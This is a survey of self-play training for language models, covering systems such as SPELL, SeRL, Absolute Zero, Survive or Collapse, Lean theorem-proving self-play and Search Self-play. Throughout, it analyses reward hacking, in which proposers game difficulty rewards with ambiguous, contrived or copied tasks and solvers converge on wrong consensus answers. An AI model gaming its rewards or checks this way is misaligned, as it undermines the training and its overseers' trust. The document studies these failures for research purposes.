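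Taking eight verdicts does not prevent this, because a majority vote removes only occasional mistakes and makes habitual ones more likely to win.

If the verifier approved every answer, training in the published system would stop, because all eight answers would earn 1, the solver would have nothing to learn from, and the proposer would earn 0. The damage to the solver has to happen earlier, while the verifier accepts many wrong answers but still rejects others.

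SPELL trains its verifier only on cases where the verifier's majority verdict agrees with the text comparison. Without this safeguard, the average score fell by 1.5 points to 45.7, which is 1.1 points below the version whose verifier was never trained. Training the verifier on its own agreement was therefore worse than not training it. With the safeguard, training the verifier added only 0.4 points, which could be noise.

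This is much milder than the failure in the exploratory runs. The model without the safeguard still finished 7.5 points above its starting score, so its verifier probably kept rejecting some wrong answers for much of training.

Yang and colleagues also found that the verifier disagreed with the text comparison less often as training went on, which they interpret as better calibration. The drop is ambiguous evidence, because the verifier is meant to accept correct answers that the comparison rejects for their wording, so some disagreement is desirable. Yang and colleagues also suggest that the proposer moved towards questions the comparison could handle, which would reduce disagreement even if the verifier had not improved.

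Neither check establishes whether the reference answer is right. Yang and colleagues argue that a wrong reference usually leads to a success rate near 0 or near 1, so the proposer gets little reward from it. This is true if the solver never or always makes the same mistake as the reference, but if it makes that mistake half the time, the proposer gets the maximum reward.

### Fairly easy questions that still pay

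The flat reward used by Chen and colleagues favors routine calculations that are just long enough to cause an occasional slip. If each of the four attempts has a 90% chance of being right, the proposer earns the reward about 34% of the time, and at 99% about 4%. A question with two equally likely readings would earn it 87.5% of the time, so the incentive towards invalid questions is stronger. Unlike R-Zero's reward, this one has no penalty for repetition.

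Chen and colleagues did not report a drift towards easy questions. Their printed examples get harder in both arithmetic and programming. In the first programming task, the model has to square every number in a list, and by step 20 it has to find the longest stretch of a list without repeated numbers. But a few examples cannot show what the typical question was like.

Chen and colleagues did examine variety in arithmetic. In one version, the model wrote 6,400 problems before training, 16 at a time, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These problems were less varied than the ones a proposer wrote one by one during training, and the solver learned less from them. They suspect that models struggle to follow a request to be "diverse" or "difficult" and do better with a measured signal of difficulty. If so, SPELL's instruction that the proposer write something new and harder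 may help less than its stored questions and documents.

### Limits on agreement and the answer 0

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer no reward. The model gets eight example problems, two from a set of 500 that people wrote and six from its own earlier output, and writes another. A task check discards near copies, questions that are very short or very long, and questions that mention pictures or graphs. It also discards any question with an agreement rate below 0.2 or above 0.8. The solver trains on the rest with the ordinary consensus reward.

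Without a reward, the proposer has no direct incentive to write easy questions. Its questions could still drift, because most of the examples come from its own output, and it will copy a type of question more if that type often passes the check. The upper limit keeps trivial questions from spreading this way, and the similarity limit does the same for close copies.

The researchers removed the filters one at a time from runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. ASDiv contains elementary word problems, and TabMWP contains problems with tables:

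| Version | MATH-500 | ASDiv | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.6 | 84.6 | 46.4 |
| Full SeRL | 52.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| Without the similarity limit | 48.8 | 87.3 | 64.6 |
| Without the agreement limits | 11.6 | 1.5 | 10.2 |

Without the agreement limits, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The solver often reasoned correctly but ended every response with 0. The same collapse occurred in the weak-supervision study, but here the model wrote the questions itself.

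Fang and colleagues blame questions that were too hard for the solver to answer consistently. But their experiment removed both limits together, so it cannot show which one mattered. There is a good case that the upper limit did, because, like the one in R-Zero's task check, it discards questions once the solver answers 0 to them almost every time.

The upper limit also matters because of how the training algorithm calculates advantages. SeRL uses Reinforce++, which compares each reward with the mean of the whole batch, whereas GRPO uses the mean for a single question. Suppose 60% of all answers in a batch match the majority answer to their question. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.49, and every answer to a unanimous question gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ +0.82, ignoring the divergence penalty. By Fang and colleagues' formula, such answers get zero advantage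 only if every question in the batch is unanimous, although they say that unanimous questions give zero advantage.

A trivial question wastes computation under GRPO, but under this algorithm it also reinforces whatever answer the solver already gives, including a wrong answer of 0. Fang and colleagues also trained with GRPO and reached similar scores, but only with the filters in place, so we don't know whether the collapse would have been slower under GRPO without them.

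### Paying the proposer for low scores

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses no vote. The proposer writes open-ended requests, and a separate *reward model*, which estimates how much people would like a response, scores the solver's attempts. The proposer's reward is the negative of the average score, so it rises as the solver does worse. This rule discourages easy requests, but it favours meaningless text and requests that no response can satisfy.

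A penalty for diverging from the original model is meant to keep the proposer writing ordinary language, but Kuba and colleagues report that some runs still eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". They also report that with one reward model, the solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not this was useful. They give no counts for these failures either.

To remedy this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate the quality of each exchange from 0 to 7. Both roles earn this score on top of their other rewards, and Kuba and colleagues say that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without the score and used GPT-4o to judge each version's responses against the original model's. An unchanged model would win a third of these comparisons.

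| Starting model | Before self-play | Without the quality score | With the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.3% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained on human-supplied requests | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The score made little difference in the first case. In the second, self-play without it left the model slightly worse than before.

Two of the seven points are for a clear request and five are for the response, and none depends on whether the request is possible. After 500 rounds of training, the proposer wrote an ordinary question about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000 rounds, it requested a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500 rounds, it requested a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's answer said the submarine might be impossible but still gave a design, for a water pressure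 about 1,000 times that at the surface instead of the correct figure of about 11 times.

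## Code self-play with and without a check on the tasks

Kuba and colleagues' system could not check whether a submarine could run on a scuba tank. When a task asks what a short program returns, an *executor* (software that runs code and reports the result) can determine both the correct answer and whether the program works. *Absolute Zero* built a self-play system around an executor. *Survive or Collapse* later removed the executor from different parts of a similar system to find out which use of it prevents collapse.

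### Programs as tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, one model is both proposer and solver. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it, and the solver has to work out a missing part:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- Given some inputs with their outputs and a short message about the program, write a program that also handles further inputs the solver has not seen.

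Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For each new task, the proposer's prompt includes several of its earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. The task check then runs the new program, which may not use packages that could harm the computer. The program must finish without an error, return something, and give the same output in two separate runs. That output becomes the answer key.

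The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it earns 0 if all or none of them succeed. The proposer therefore earns the most for tasks that the solver rarely gets right. With eight attempts, it earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once and 0.125 for one that the solver gets right seven times.

This reward would favour unpredictable programs if the check didn't reject them. Suppose a program prints a set of three words. Python doesn't guarantee the order, so there are six possible outputs. If the solver's guesses are spread evenly over the six, about one in six matches the recorded output, and the proposer gets a reward of about 0.83 even though the solver can learn nothing from the task. R-Zero rewarded ambiguous questions in much the same way.

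Running each program twice catches most such programs but not all. If the six orders are equally likely, the two runs agree one time in six, and the program then passes. A program that gives an unusual output in one run out of ten passes 82% of the time. Python chooses the order of such a set when it starts, so the test works only if each run uses a new Python process.

The system improved all the models in this table, which gives average scores on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks:

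| Model | Programming, before | Programming, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The largest gains were in mathematics, although every training task was a program. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined where the gains come from by giving trained and untrained versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better than the untrained ones when only a few attempts were counted. With many attempts, the untrained models solved slightly more problems, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training seems mostly to have made the models more likely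 to produce solutions they could already reach, as *DeepSeekMath* found for training with an answer key.

An executor doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. In one variant of *Absolute Zero*, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones so that the tasks would get steadily harder. It often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned the result. Such a program runs and gives the same output every time, but it makes the task no harder than the one the solver has already seen. Some programs contained variables that revealed the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance, so the researchers left them in. They also tried showing the proposer mainly its most recent programs, but went back to choosing examples at random after seeing signs of a possible collapse.

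### Two rewards and a filter

*Survive or Collapse* kept only the task of predicting a program's output. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps, with 16 attempts per group, and varied three things. The solver was rewarded either for matching the executor's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer's reward depended either on real outputs or on the outputs the proposer claimed for its programs. The researchers also switched the task check, which ran each program twice, on or off.

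With the check on, an executor ran every program, even when neither reward used the result. The training therefore had outside information about which tasks were valid, but not about which answers were right.

The model's earlier exposure to Python, and Python programs whose outputs are hard to determine, could have affected the results. To rule out these complications, the researchers repeated the experiment in a small language they had invented. It has fifteen operations, such as ADD, MAX and a choice between two values, and an expression like MAX(ADD(x, y), 3) gives exactly one whole number for each pair of x and y. The check runs each expression on 25 pairs of inputs and rejects it if it fails on any of them, for example by dividing by zero.

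| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Task check | Python | Small language, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | about 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | Stable | about 0.60 |
| Self-claimed | Agreement | On | Stable | about 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | Collapse | about 0.53 |
| Self-claimed | Grounded | Off | Collapse | about 0.53 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | Collapse | 0.38 |
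| Self-claimed | Agreement | Off | Collapse | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the check was stable and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. The researchers conclude that a strict check is enough for stability and that no reward they tried can replace it.

The results in the small language support only part of this. Without the check, a solver with a grounded reward stayed at about its starting accuracy. The researchers explain that the language makes the check redundant because its expressions cannot have ambiguous outputs. A grounded reward was therefore enough to prevent collapse when the tasks had determinate answers.

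It is less clear that the check helped the model learn there. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The difference between 0.53 and 0.60 is about ten questions and could be sampling error, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large for that.

### Wrong agreement and unpredictable programs

The results suggest that training can collapse in two ways. In one, which also occurred with SRT and TTRL, a wrong answer wins the vote and training makes it more common. This can happen without an ambiguous program. In the small language, only the solvers rewarded for agreement fell below their starting accuracy.

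The other problem comes from the programs, and it can harm even a solver with a grounded reward. If a program prints a set whose order changes between runs, the executor's output is only one of several valid outputs. A solver that follows the program correctly can then get no reward, while a different guess matches by luck, and training reinforces whatever the solver wrote before that guess.

Decimal fractions cause a related problem. Python displays 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because it stores fractions in binary and rounds them. If a solver does the arithmetic correctly and answers 0.3, a strict comparison marks it wrong. Running the program twice would not expose this, since the same computer normally prints the same digits. The check in *Survive or Collapse* evidently removed enough bad programs to keep training stable, but running a program twice cannot guarantee that its output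 is a fair test of reasoning.

During training, the researchers measured the *gap* between agreement and true accuracy. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give the majority answer. If that answer is right, agreement and accuracy are both 0.75 and the gap is 0. If it is wrong and the other four attempts are right, accuracy is 0.25 and the gap is 0.5. A gap of 1 means every attempt agrees and none is correct. When the solver trained on Python tasks with an agreement reward and no check on the tasks, the gap rose to about 1.0 within about 200 steps, so the solver was receiving nearly the full reward for answers that were almost all wrong.

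An average gap of 0.44 also means that the majority answer was wrong on at least 44% of the tasks. The gap is 0 on a task whose majority answer is right, and at most 1 on any other task.

*Survive or Collapse* argues that corrupted tasks earn more agreement reward than clean ones. One possible reason is that the solver can make mistakes at many points in a long but valid program, so its wrong attempts end in different answers. But if the output depends on the order of a set, the solver can't calculate that order, and every attempt may make the same guess, such as the order in which the set's elements appear in the code. All 16 attempts then earn the full reward, whether or not the executor prints that order.

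Invalid questions in R-Zero, by contrast, often split the votes. The solver's answers to a broken task probably agree when it usually fills in the missing information the same way, and disagree otherwise. Neither high nor low agreement reliably shows that a task is valid.

### What a small leak does

Real checks make mistakes, so the researchers also tested imperfect ones. These let every valid Python program into the training pool and let each invalid one in with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. The researchers measured accuracy on an in-domain test set, which matched the training task, and on a mixed set, which also included easier questions and other kinds of task.

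With no leak, the gap was 0.16 and in-domain accuracy was 0.674. With a 5% leak, the gap rose to 0.44 but accuracy fell only to 0.668, so the test score alone would not have revealed the problem. Scores on the two test sets diverged at higher leak rates. In-domain accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but it was 0.004 with a 40% leak. The mixed score at 40% was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model could no longer do the task it was practising. The mixed score fell below its starting value only with a 70% leak, when it dropped from 0.316 to 0.305.

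The share of invalid programs in the pool depends on both the check's leak rate and the share of the proposer's programs that are invalid. If half of the proposer's programs are invalid, a check that lets through 5% of invalid programs makes about 5% of the admitted programs invalid. If 90% are invalid, the same leak rate makes about 31% of the admitted programs invalid. The effect of a leaky check on the training data can therefore change during training, because the proposer changes.

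This may help explain why 5% widened the gap so much. If only 5% of the programs in the pool were invalid, they could add at most 0.05 to the gap by themselves, but it rose by 0.28. So either the proposer was writing far more invalid programs than valid ones, or training on a few invalid programs also changed the solver's answers to valid ones. The researchers describe a cycle in which bad tasks enter the pool and change what the proposer writes next, which leads to more bad tasks. Work on noisy checkers with a fixed set of questions, where this cycle cannot occur, predicts that training can tolerate much more error.

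A developer might want to relax the check because training can stall under a strict one. With a strict check, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly for nearly 300 as it went back over old tasks, and then hardly at all. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the pool. *Position*, which also reports experiments with a coding loop, attributes such plateaus to new tasks that add data but nothing the model can still learn.

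Leaks did not help with this, and the strictest check gave the best accuracy on both test sets. Leaks of up to 20% also did not change the share of programs entering the pool, because most programs failed a different requirement by being too easy or too hard for the solver. The researchers recommend adding tasks from outside instead.

They also tested whether invalid programs were harmful only at the start, by using the strict check for 150 steps and then allowing a 5% leak. This run did about as well as the strict run until step 400. At step 450 its in-domain accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run, and at step 500 the scores were 0.481 and 0.686.

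The delay of at least 250 steps suggests that a short trial of a looser check could look harmless. But the result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which a 5% leak from the first step left accuracy at 0.668. A model exposed to fewer invalid programs should not have ended up so much worse. Early exposure might protect the model, but large variation between runs is at least as likely. Repeating both schedules several times would show which explanation is right.

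### Does a proposer that knows the answers speed up collapse?

*Survive or Collapse* includes Python runs that had no check on the tasks and rewarded the solver for agreement among its answers. In these runs, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used claimed ones, a result the researchers call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded proposer concentrates training on clean tasks, where the solver can come to agree on wrong answers fastest.

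The claim is about speed, but on the small language the solver's final accuracy was higher with a grounded proposer (0.38) than with an ungrounded one (0.18), a difference of 30 questions out of 150. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a run can fall sooner and still end higher. But the researchers designed the small language to remove Python's quirks, and a grounded proposer was associated with less damage there. It would therefore be unwise to conclude from the Python runs that developers should keep real answers away from the proposer.

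The explanation also fits poorly with the claim that corrupted tasks earn more agreement reward. If the solver's answers agree most easily on those tasks, a proposer that writes fewer of them should slow the collapse.

GRPO offers a partial explanation, because a high reward does not necessarily produce a large update. Bay and Yearick's update formula gives a multiplier of 0.24 when 15 of 16 attempts agree and 0.48 when 10 agree. Corrupted tasks might have high agreement from the start and therefore change the model little, while clean tasks with divided votes change it more. But this explains only why agreement would rise quickly. The majority answer on a clean task is often right, and strengthening a right answer would raise accuracy.

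The proposer's reward may complete the explanation. If the study kept the 1 − s rule from *Absolute Zero*, a grounded proposer gets the highest reward for programs that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. The majority answer on those programs is likely to be wrong, so the proposer would in effect be rewarded for finding tasks on which training for agreement reinforces the solver's mistakes.

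This explanation doesn't assume that clean tasks are easy to agree on. It could be tested by rewarding the proposer for programs that the solver usually gets right, which should shrink the effect if the explanation is correct. But it doesn't explain the result in the small language, where the same incentive should have made the grounded proposer more harmful.

### Filter the tasks or redesign the rewards?

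*Survive or Collapse* concludes that researchers would gain more from controlling which tasks enter training than from designing better rewards. Several experiments that kept an executor and changed only the proposer's reward give a sense of what a reward can do:

- Chae and colleagues replaced 1 − s with a reward that peaks when half of the attempts succeed, the target that R-Zero uses. Validation accuracy fell by 2%.
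- In *Absolute Zero*, training the solver alone lowered the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 45.4.
- *CompassPlay* rewards a program if learning to solve it would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as learning from 32 worked mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 58.4 in programming with this reward and 56.9 with 1 − s, and 50.4 and 47.7 in mathematics, averaged over three runs.

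These effects are between one and three points, whereas removing the check from the Python runs destroyed the model, which supports the researchers' order of priorities. The *CompassPlay* result still matters because a filter can only reject bad tasks, while a reward can lead the proposer to write more useful ones. The gain in mathematics is uncertain because the three runs varied by about three points. The reward also depends on solutions from outside the loop. In the same experiments, a single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 in mathematics, so the 1 − s reward may have added nothing there.

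*Survive or Collapse* compared grounded rewards only with rewards based on agreement or on claimed answers, so its results don't rule out that some other reward would be enough to keep training stable. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* reports that grounded rewards reliably avoided the instability and loss of variety common in self-play, which suggests that the reward matters more for stability. It also found that well-posed questions mattered more for learning than correct solutions did, which supports filtering the tasks.

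*Absolute Zero* penalizes the proposer for a program that fails the check and also keeps the program out of training. The penalty makes bad programs rarer over time, but only the exclusion protects the solver from those the proposer has already written.

A strict check is also not always sufficient. The collapses in SRT and in the larger runs of He and colleagues happened on human-written competition problems, which are presumably almost all valid, so a perfect check on validity would have changed little.

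Several things could have protected the runs in *Survive or Collapse*. The model may have been right more often about short programs than about competition problems, so that the vote usually reinforced correct answers. The solver may also have trained mostly on tasks it had already seen, if the pool stopped growing under an agreement reward as it did under a grounded one. Training on small, repeated sets was stable in He and colleagues' experiments too. Finally, the runs may have been too short, at 700 steps, to collapse.

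### Tasks that no program can run

A math problem written in words can't be run like code. Contradictory conditions don't produce an error message, and there is no program to run twice to see whether the output stays the same. R-Zero therefore filtered questions by agreement among the model's answers, which let invalid questions through more readily than valid ones. This difference can't serve as a warning either, because measuring it requires the true answers.

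In some subjects, an existing program can check the tasks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of constraints, and a standard optimization program computes the best value. The proposer's reward is the product of three factors: whether the problem is valid, whether the code reproduces this value, and whether the solver can learn from the problem's structure. Because the factors are multiplied, an interesting structure cannot make up for an invalid problem. The reward's design also mattered, since performance fell when the researchers used a simple pass or fail instead.

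For open-ended tasks, *SCOPE* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model to score the solver's answers and decide which of the proposer's tasks to admit. Without this check, the proposer wrote generic tasks unrelated to the document it was supposed to use, because they earned a high reward. A frozen judge cannot change as the solver trains, but it still misses whatever the original model misses. In R-Quest, a judge that never changed worked less well than one that kept learning.

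The model could also turn its question into a program and run it. Chen and colleagues do something similar for programming problems, where the proposer writes tests that the solver's code must pass. The executor applies the tests correctly, but the tests are still based on the model's own idea of what the code should do.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, measured how much this matters. They also used Qwen3-4B-Base, which they first trained to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote one-sentence tasks with programs to compute the answers. For example, a task might ask how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7 are at most 5. The answer is 2, but the model's program counts only the 3 and returns 1. The program runs without an error and gives the same answer every time, so it would pass the check in either of the systems above.

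In the first round of one run, the executor's answer repeated the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds of training on such answers, the model answered correctly in at most 3% of attempts on tasks where the misreading and the correct reading give different answers. The rate rose to between 23% and 58% when a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs instead. This improvement depended on knowing which model was free of the error, which nobody knows in ordinary training.

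The executor did correct mistakes about Python itself. Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. The untrained model got such questions wrong in 61% of attempts. Training on executed outputs reduced this error, and a second one about division with negative numbers, to between 4% and 19%. Running a program can correct a model's mistakes about what the program does, but it can't show whether the program answers the question.

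Even a correct answer key may not fix a mistake that the model makes almost every time. Chauhan and colleagues also trained the model to count from zero when a task asked for "the k-th smallest" number, and it then did so in at least 99% of attempts. The copy without the misreading supplied the right answer to 395 of 428 such tasks. But the training program kept a task only if one to seven of eight attempts were correct. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a task passes about 8% of the time, so the filter discarded nearly all the tasks that could have corrected the error. Most of the systems described so far have a similar rule.

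The tasks that get through can also teach the model the wrong rule. Every example the model had seen of "at most n" used a list that contained n, and it kept writing tasks of that kind. Once it had learned to count n itself, it also began to count the nearest number above n when n was missing from the list, in 18% to 38% of attempts. When the researchers asked the model for tasks with n missing from the list, it wrote none in the 2,061 attempts that they could check, while 27% of the tasks from the copy without the misreading were of this kind.

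## Self-play with outside answers: the gaming that remains

R-Zero always used a consensus reward for the solver together with a difficulty reward for the proposer, so audits of its questions could not show which reward caused which failure. Other self-play systems still reward the proposer for difficulty but check the solver's answers against something outside the model, so any gaming that remains in them cannot come from a consensus reward.

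Formal mathematics offers the strictest check. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. The Lean compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the solver earns no reward for repeating a mistake that many of its answers share. But when the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, the proposer still learned to write theorems that earned a high reward and taught the solver little.

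### How Self-Guided Self-Play rewards the proposer

The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. The solver and the proposer start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained on Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer reads each target that the solver has not yet proved and writes a related theorem that should be easier.
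2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and the compiler checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on the product of two scores, one for difficulty and one for quality.

The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Ignoring the 30% rule, a theorem that the solver proves with probability p per attempt has an average score of (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This peaks at about 0.65 when p is about 0.26, so the proposer earns the most for theorems that the solver proves roughly one time in four.

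An unprovable theorem wastes computation but does no other harm. No proof of it passes the compiler, so the solver has nothing to learn from and the proposer earns zero. In R-Zero, by contrast, a question with no answer could earn its proposer the full reward and give the solver a false label.

The quality score comes from the *Guide*, a third copy of the starting model that does not change during self-play. It rates the new theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, adds up to 2 points for a simple conclusion, and adds 1 if the theorem has no redundant assumptions. If the conclusion is very complex, the whole score is 0.

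### Valid proofs of contrived theorems

Bailey and colleagues also ran the system without the Guide, so that only difficulty counted. After about 4 million outputs, the proposer had drifted towards theorems whose conclusions join many claims with "or". The share of these theorems rose above 80%, compared with under 10% among the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets.

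A likely reason is that joining claims with "or" is an easy way to adjust difficulty. To prove "A or B or C or D", the solver has to prove only one of the four claims. If it can prove only B and picks a claim at random, it succeeds one time in four, which is close to the rate at which the difficulty score peaks. The theorem may require no harder mathematics than B. The compiler correctly accepts each proof, but the solver is mostly practising guessing which claim to work on.

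Without the Guide, the proposer also wrote far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but at every point in training the solver had proved fewer targets than with the Guide. The number of usable training tasks was therefore a misleading measure of progress. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of targets each version would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it.

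This difference is small. When they refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the other estimate is equally uncertain, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. The Guide clearly changed what the proposer wrote, but its benefit to the solver is much less certain.

The share of "or" theorems is also low under the Guide partly because its instructions tell it to penalize them. The researchers wrote these instructions during a long trial run, in which they read the proposer's theorems for flaws and told the Guide to penalize the ones they found. People therefore had to discover this gaming before the Guide could discourage it. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that learns during training.

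The Guide's instructions do not mention contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver that assumes x > 3 and x < 2 can validly prove that x = 100. When the researchers filtered the target theorems, they told the judge to count such cases as solvable. Contradictory conditions were the most common flaw in R-Zero's invalid questions. In Lean, a theorem with this flaw has a correct but worthless proof, and measuring the length of the theorem's conclusion would not reveal it.

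### Even a flawed proposer can help

Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more than adding the Guide. In one run, the proposer saw no targets and earned only the difficulty score. It wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than it did without a proposer. When the proposer saw the targets but still had no Guide, it helped substantially.

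Freezing the proposer prevents it from learning to game its reward, but this worked less well than training it without the Guide, even though the proposer then drifted towards contrived theorems. The solver soon learned to prove most of what the frozen proposer wrote, so the supply of useful new theorems shrank.

The full system's estimated final success rate was about 7% higher than that of training on the targets alone. After 8 million outputs, it had proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that the solver never proved when it trained without a proposer.

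This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver's attempts became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer earns nothing in either case, so it stopped learning. Answers also lose variety under a consensus reward, but here the compiler had graded every proof, so uniform answers alone are not evidence that a model has gamed a vote.

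### Rewarding useful tasks led to copying

A proposer might write more useful tasks if its reward measured their effect on the solver. *CompassPlay* measures this effect by comparing gradients, and tests the method on the same 3,323 Lean theorems as well as on coding. In the Lean experiments, the proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. The proposer's reward is the cosine between the solver's gradient on proofs of the new theorem and the solver's gradient on the proof of the old one.

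The easiest way to earn a high reward is to copy the old theorem and change only the names, because the proofs and gradients are then nearly the same. By round 39, 77.5% of the eligible theorems were exact copies except for names and spacing, compared with 0.27% when the reward depended only on difficulty. By round 75, 96% were close copies, as measured by overlap in words and symbols.

This happened because the proposer could see the theorem that defined its reward. Lean verified every proof, so a weak checker was not the cause. In the coding experiments, the proposer never saw the 32 worked mathematics solutions that served as the reference, so it could not copy them directly.

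To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplies the cosine by one minus the overlap with the old theorem, so an identical theorem earns zero. With this penalty, exact copies made up about 1% of the theorems at round 40. Rewarding low overlap alone also prevented copying, but the solver proved fewer targets than it did with the difficulty reward.

After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The difference is less than 1% of the targets, and each method had only one run. The evidence that the combined reward is more efficient is stronger, because it reached 2,010 targets after 93 rounds and used 40% less computing time.

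### Measuring what a solver can still learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose a way to separate useful structure from noise in self-written tasks. They use a quantity called *epiplexity*, which depends on both the data and the model that learns from it. The idea is to find the model that minimizes the sum of two lengths:

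description of the model + data that the model still cannot predict.

Epiplexity is the first length, measured for the best model within a fixed budget of parameters and computation. It represents patterns worth learning, while the second length represents what still looks random to a model with that budget.

In practice, they estimate epiplexity by adding up how much less surprising each token is after training than when the model first saw it. If the model first gives a token a probability of 1/8 and later gives it 1/2, the token's surprise falls from 3 bits to 1, which adds 2 bits to the estimate. A token the model could already predict adds almost nothing. Neither does a random digit, which stays unpredictable unless the model memorizes it.

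Trivial and hopeless tasks therefore add little to the estimate. Unlike a success rate, the measure might also distinguish a solver that is learning a new method from one that is guessing between two options.

In small experiments with the three kinds of programming task from *Absolute Zero*, Liu and colleagues found that epiplexity fluctuated sharply during self-play rather than rising steadily. Tasks that asked for a program matching given examples contained much more learnable information than tasks that asked for a missing input or output. The estimate also rose and then fell as the solver got larger. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to larger models memorizing the data.

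They caution that the measure is recent and not widely validated, and that learnable information may not help with the intended task. For example, the repeated structure of the theorems full of "or" could be easy to learn but useless for proving the targets. Epiplexity could help researchers notice that a curriculum has run out of new patterns, but they would still need to test whether its patterns are worth learning.

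### A known answer does not make a question answerable

In Lean, the compiler checks a proof against the theorem, but a system that searches documents has no such checker. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a known answer, such as a person's name. The proposer looks up related facts and writes a difficult question with that answer. The solver then searches for the answer without seeing what the proposer found, and another model judges whether the solver's response matches the known answer.

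The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate. Unlike the reward in *Absolute Zero*, it does not fall to zero when every attempt fails. The proposer could therefore earn the maximum by writing a question unrelated to the known answer.

To prevent this, the researchers first had the solver try to answer each question without searching, using all the documents that the proposer retrieved. The question enters training only if the solver's answer matches the known one. Simpler rules reject questions that are very short, contain the answer or were written without a search.

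A proposer can still game this check by, for example, retrieving five biographies and asking, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver can find the answer in those documents, but the question makes no sense without them. The proposer earns the full reward because the solver cannot find the intended answer by searching. To make this harder, Lu and colleagues added unrelated documents from other searches, which the proposer could not anticipate.

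The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three tests of general knowledge and four tests that require combining several facts:

| Version | General knowledge | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Without the document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With one unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
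| With four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training produced almost no improvement without the check, even though every question came with an answer from outside the model. With it, accuracy on general knowledge rose by about ten points. The effect of the unrelated documents is less clear, because accuracy on the harder tests fell with one document, rose with four and fell again with seven. Some of this variation may be noise.

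In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the system and found that only 8.3% of the questions from early in training passed the check. They attribute this partly to the proposer starting from a bare answer, with little information about how that answer relates to other facts. Their method gives the proposer a chain of linked facts and gives the solver partial credit for mentioning the right links. It raised the same model's average score from 47.1 to 49.5.

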